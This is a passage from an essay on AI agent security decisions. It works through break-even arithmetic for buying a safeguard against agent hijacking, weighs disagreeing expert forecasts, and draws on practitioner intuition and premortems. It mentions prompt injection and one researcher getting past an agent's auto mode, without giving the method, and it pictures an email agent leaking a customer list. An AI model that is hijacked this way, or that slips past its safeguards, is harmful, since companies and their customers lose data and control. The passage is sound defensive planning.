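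### A $1,000 safeguard

Even after all this, two well-informed people may give very different probabilities. Whether the difference matters depends on the decision.

Suppose a company could lose $2 million if someone hijacks its agent, and a safeguard that would prevent this costs $1,000 a year. If *p* is the yearly probability of the loss without the safeguard, the expected loss is *p* × $2,000,000. The safeguard is worth buying if this is more than $1,000, so the break-even probability is

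1,000/2,000,000 = 1/2,000

One expert, a pessimist, thinks the yearly risk is 1 in 100. The other thinks it is 1 in 10,000.

| | Pessimist (1 in 100) | Optimist (1 in 10,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected yearly loss without the safeguard | $20,000 | $200 |
| Buy it for $1,000? | Yes | No |
| Buy it for $150? | Yes | Yes |

At $1,000, the experts disagree because their estimates lie on opposite sides of the break-even point. At $150, that point falls to about 1 in 13,000, which is below both estimates, so both would buy. They still differ by a factor of 100 about the risk, and the company doesn't need to know which of them is right. (It does need to know how well the safeguard works. If it prevents only half of these losses, the break-even point doubles to about 1 in 6,700, and the optimist would no longer pay $150.)

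The company can make the $1,000 decision without settling the dispute either. If *w* is the probability it gives to the pessimist being right, buying pays when

*w* × 1/100 + (1 − *w*) × 1/10,000 > 1/2,000

which works out to *w* > 4%. To turn the safeguard down, the company would have to be more than 96% sure of the optimist. Very few forecasters on any subject have earned that much trust.

The company could also spend too much on finding out who is right. If it thinks each expert is equally likely to be correct, it should buy the safeguard. If it then learned for certain that the optimist was right, it could save the $1,000 and accept an expected loss of $200, a gain of $800. There is a 50% chance of learning that, so the information is worth at most $400 a year. A $15,000 study to settle the argument would waste money unless other decisions also depended on it.

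This arithmetic favours pessimists, and someone could abuse it. A consultant who says the yearly risk is 1 in 2 needs only a 0.1% chance of being right to justify the same purchase, and a few per cent would justify a much more expensive one. The company therefore has as much reason to score its pessimists' predictions as its optimists'. Fifty safeguards at $1,000 each also cost $50,000, and some will protect against the same thing.

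Many decisions about agents resemble the $150 case. Users lose almost nothing by removing an email agent's permission to delete messages if its job is to sort them, or by keeping an experimental agent away from the production database. People should take these precautions today whether they think prompt injection will be solved by 2028 or never. At the other extreme, an agent that reads public web pages and can't reach anything private may be worth running even if the pessimists are right.

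Whether failures are fixable matters more for plans that are expensive to reverse. If a bank designs a product with no containment because it assumes models will resist all attacks by the time it launches in two years, it is relying on the one judgment of the four that nobody's intuition is good for. If it can afford to, it should choose a design that works whether or not that assumption turns out to be true.

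### Knowledge that only practitioners have

Practitioners may object that these procedures discard knowledge nobody else has. Much of what they know never appears in a test or a log, and they can't always explain it. If a company considers only evidence that someone can score, it will learn about new dangers late.

The objection is partly right, and Kahneman and Klein describe an example. Nurses in an intensive care unit for newborns could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive. At first they couldn't say how. Some of their cues had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. A hospital that trusted only published criteria would have treated some of those babies too late. Security has had similar cases. Johann Rehberger got past auto mode with a technique that differed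 from the prompt injections in Anthropic's commissioned test, and thinking of it required a feel for how agents go wrong.

Researchers asked the nurses about particular babies, incident by incident, until they had identified the cues the nurses relied on. They confirmed the findings with nurses at another hospital and then wrote a training programme for new staff. The nurses' intuition started an inquiry that let other people use what the nurses knew. An engineer who feels uneasy about an agent could be interviewed in the same way about the sessions that caused the unease, and someone could then look for the same signs in other sessions.

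Klein's "premortem" is a quicker way to collect such knowledge. Before a launch, the team imagines that the project has ended in disaster, and everyone spends two minutes writing down why. A facilitator then asks each person for their reasons, starting with the leader. People find more faults when they assume the failure is certain, and a junior engineer can mention a worry without seeming disloyal. For the email agent, the team might imagine that it sent the customer list to a stranger.

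Sometimes there is no time for interviews. A fire commander with a bad feeling about a floor should get everyone out and explain later. The same goes for an engineer who sees an agent behaving oddly, since a pause takes a few minutes and a deleted database may do far more damage. The company can let any engineer stop an agent on a hunch and still ask for evidence before anyone gives it more access. Hunches that an agent is safe need more scrutiny because a mistaken one may go unnoticed until an attacker finds the problem, whereas people soon discover a false alarm when they look and find nothing wrong. False alarms still waste time, and if an engineer stops the agent every day over nothing, the company can eventually score that record too.
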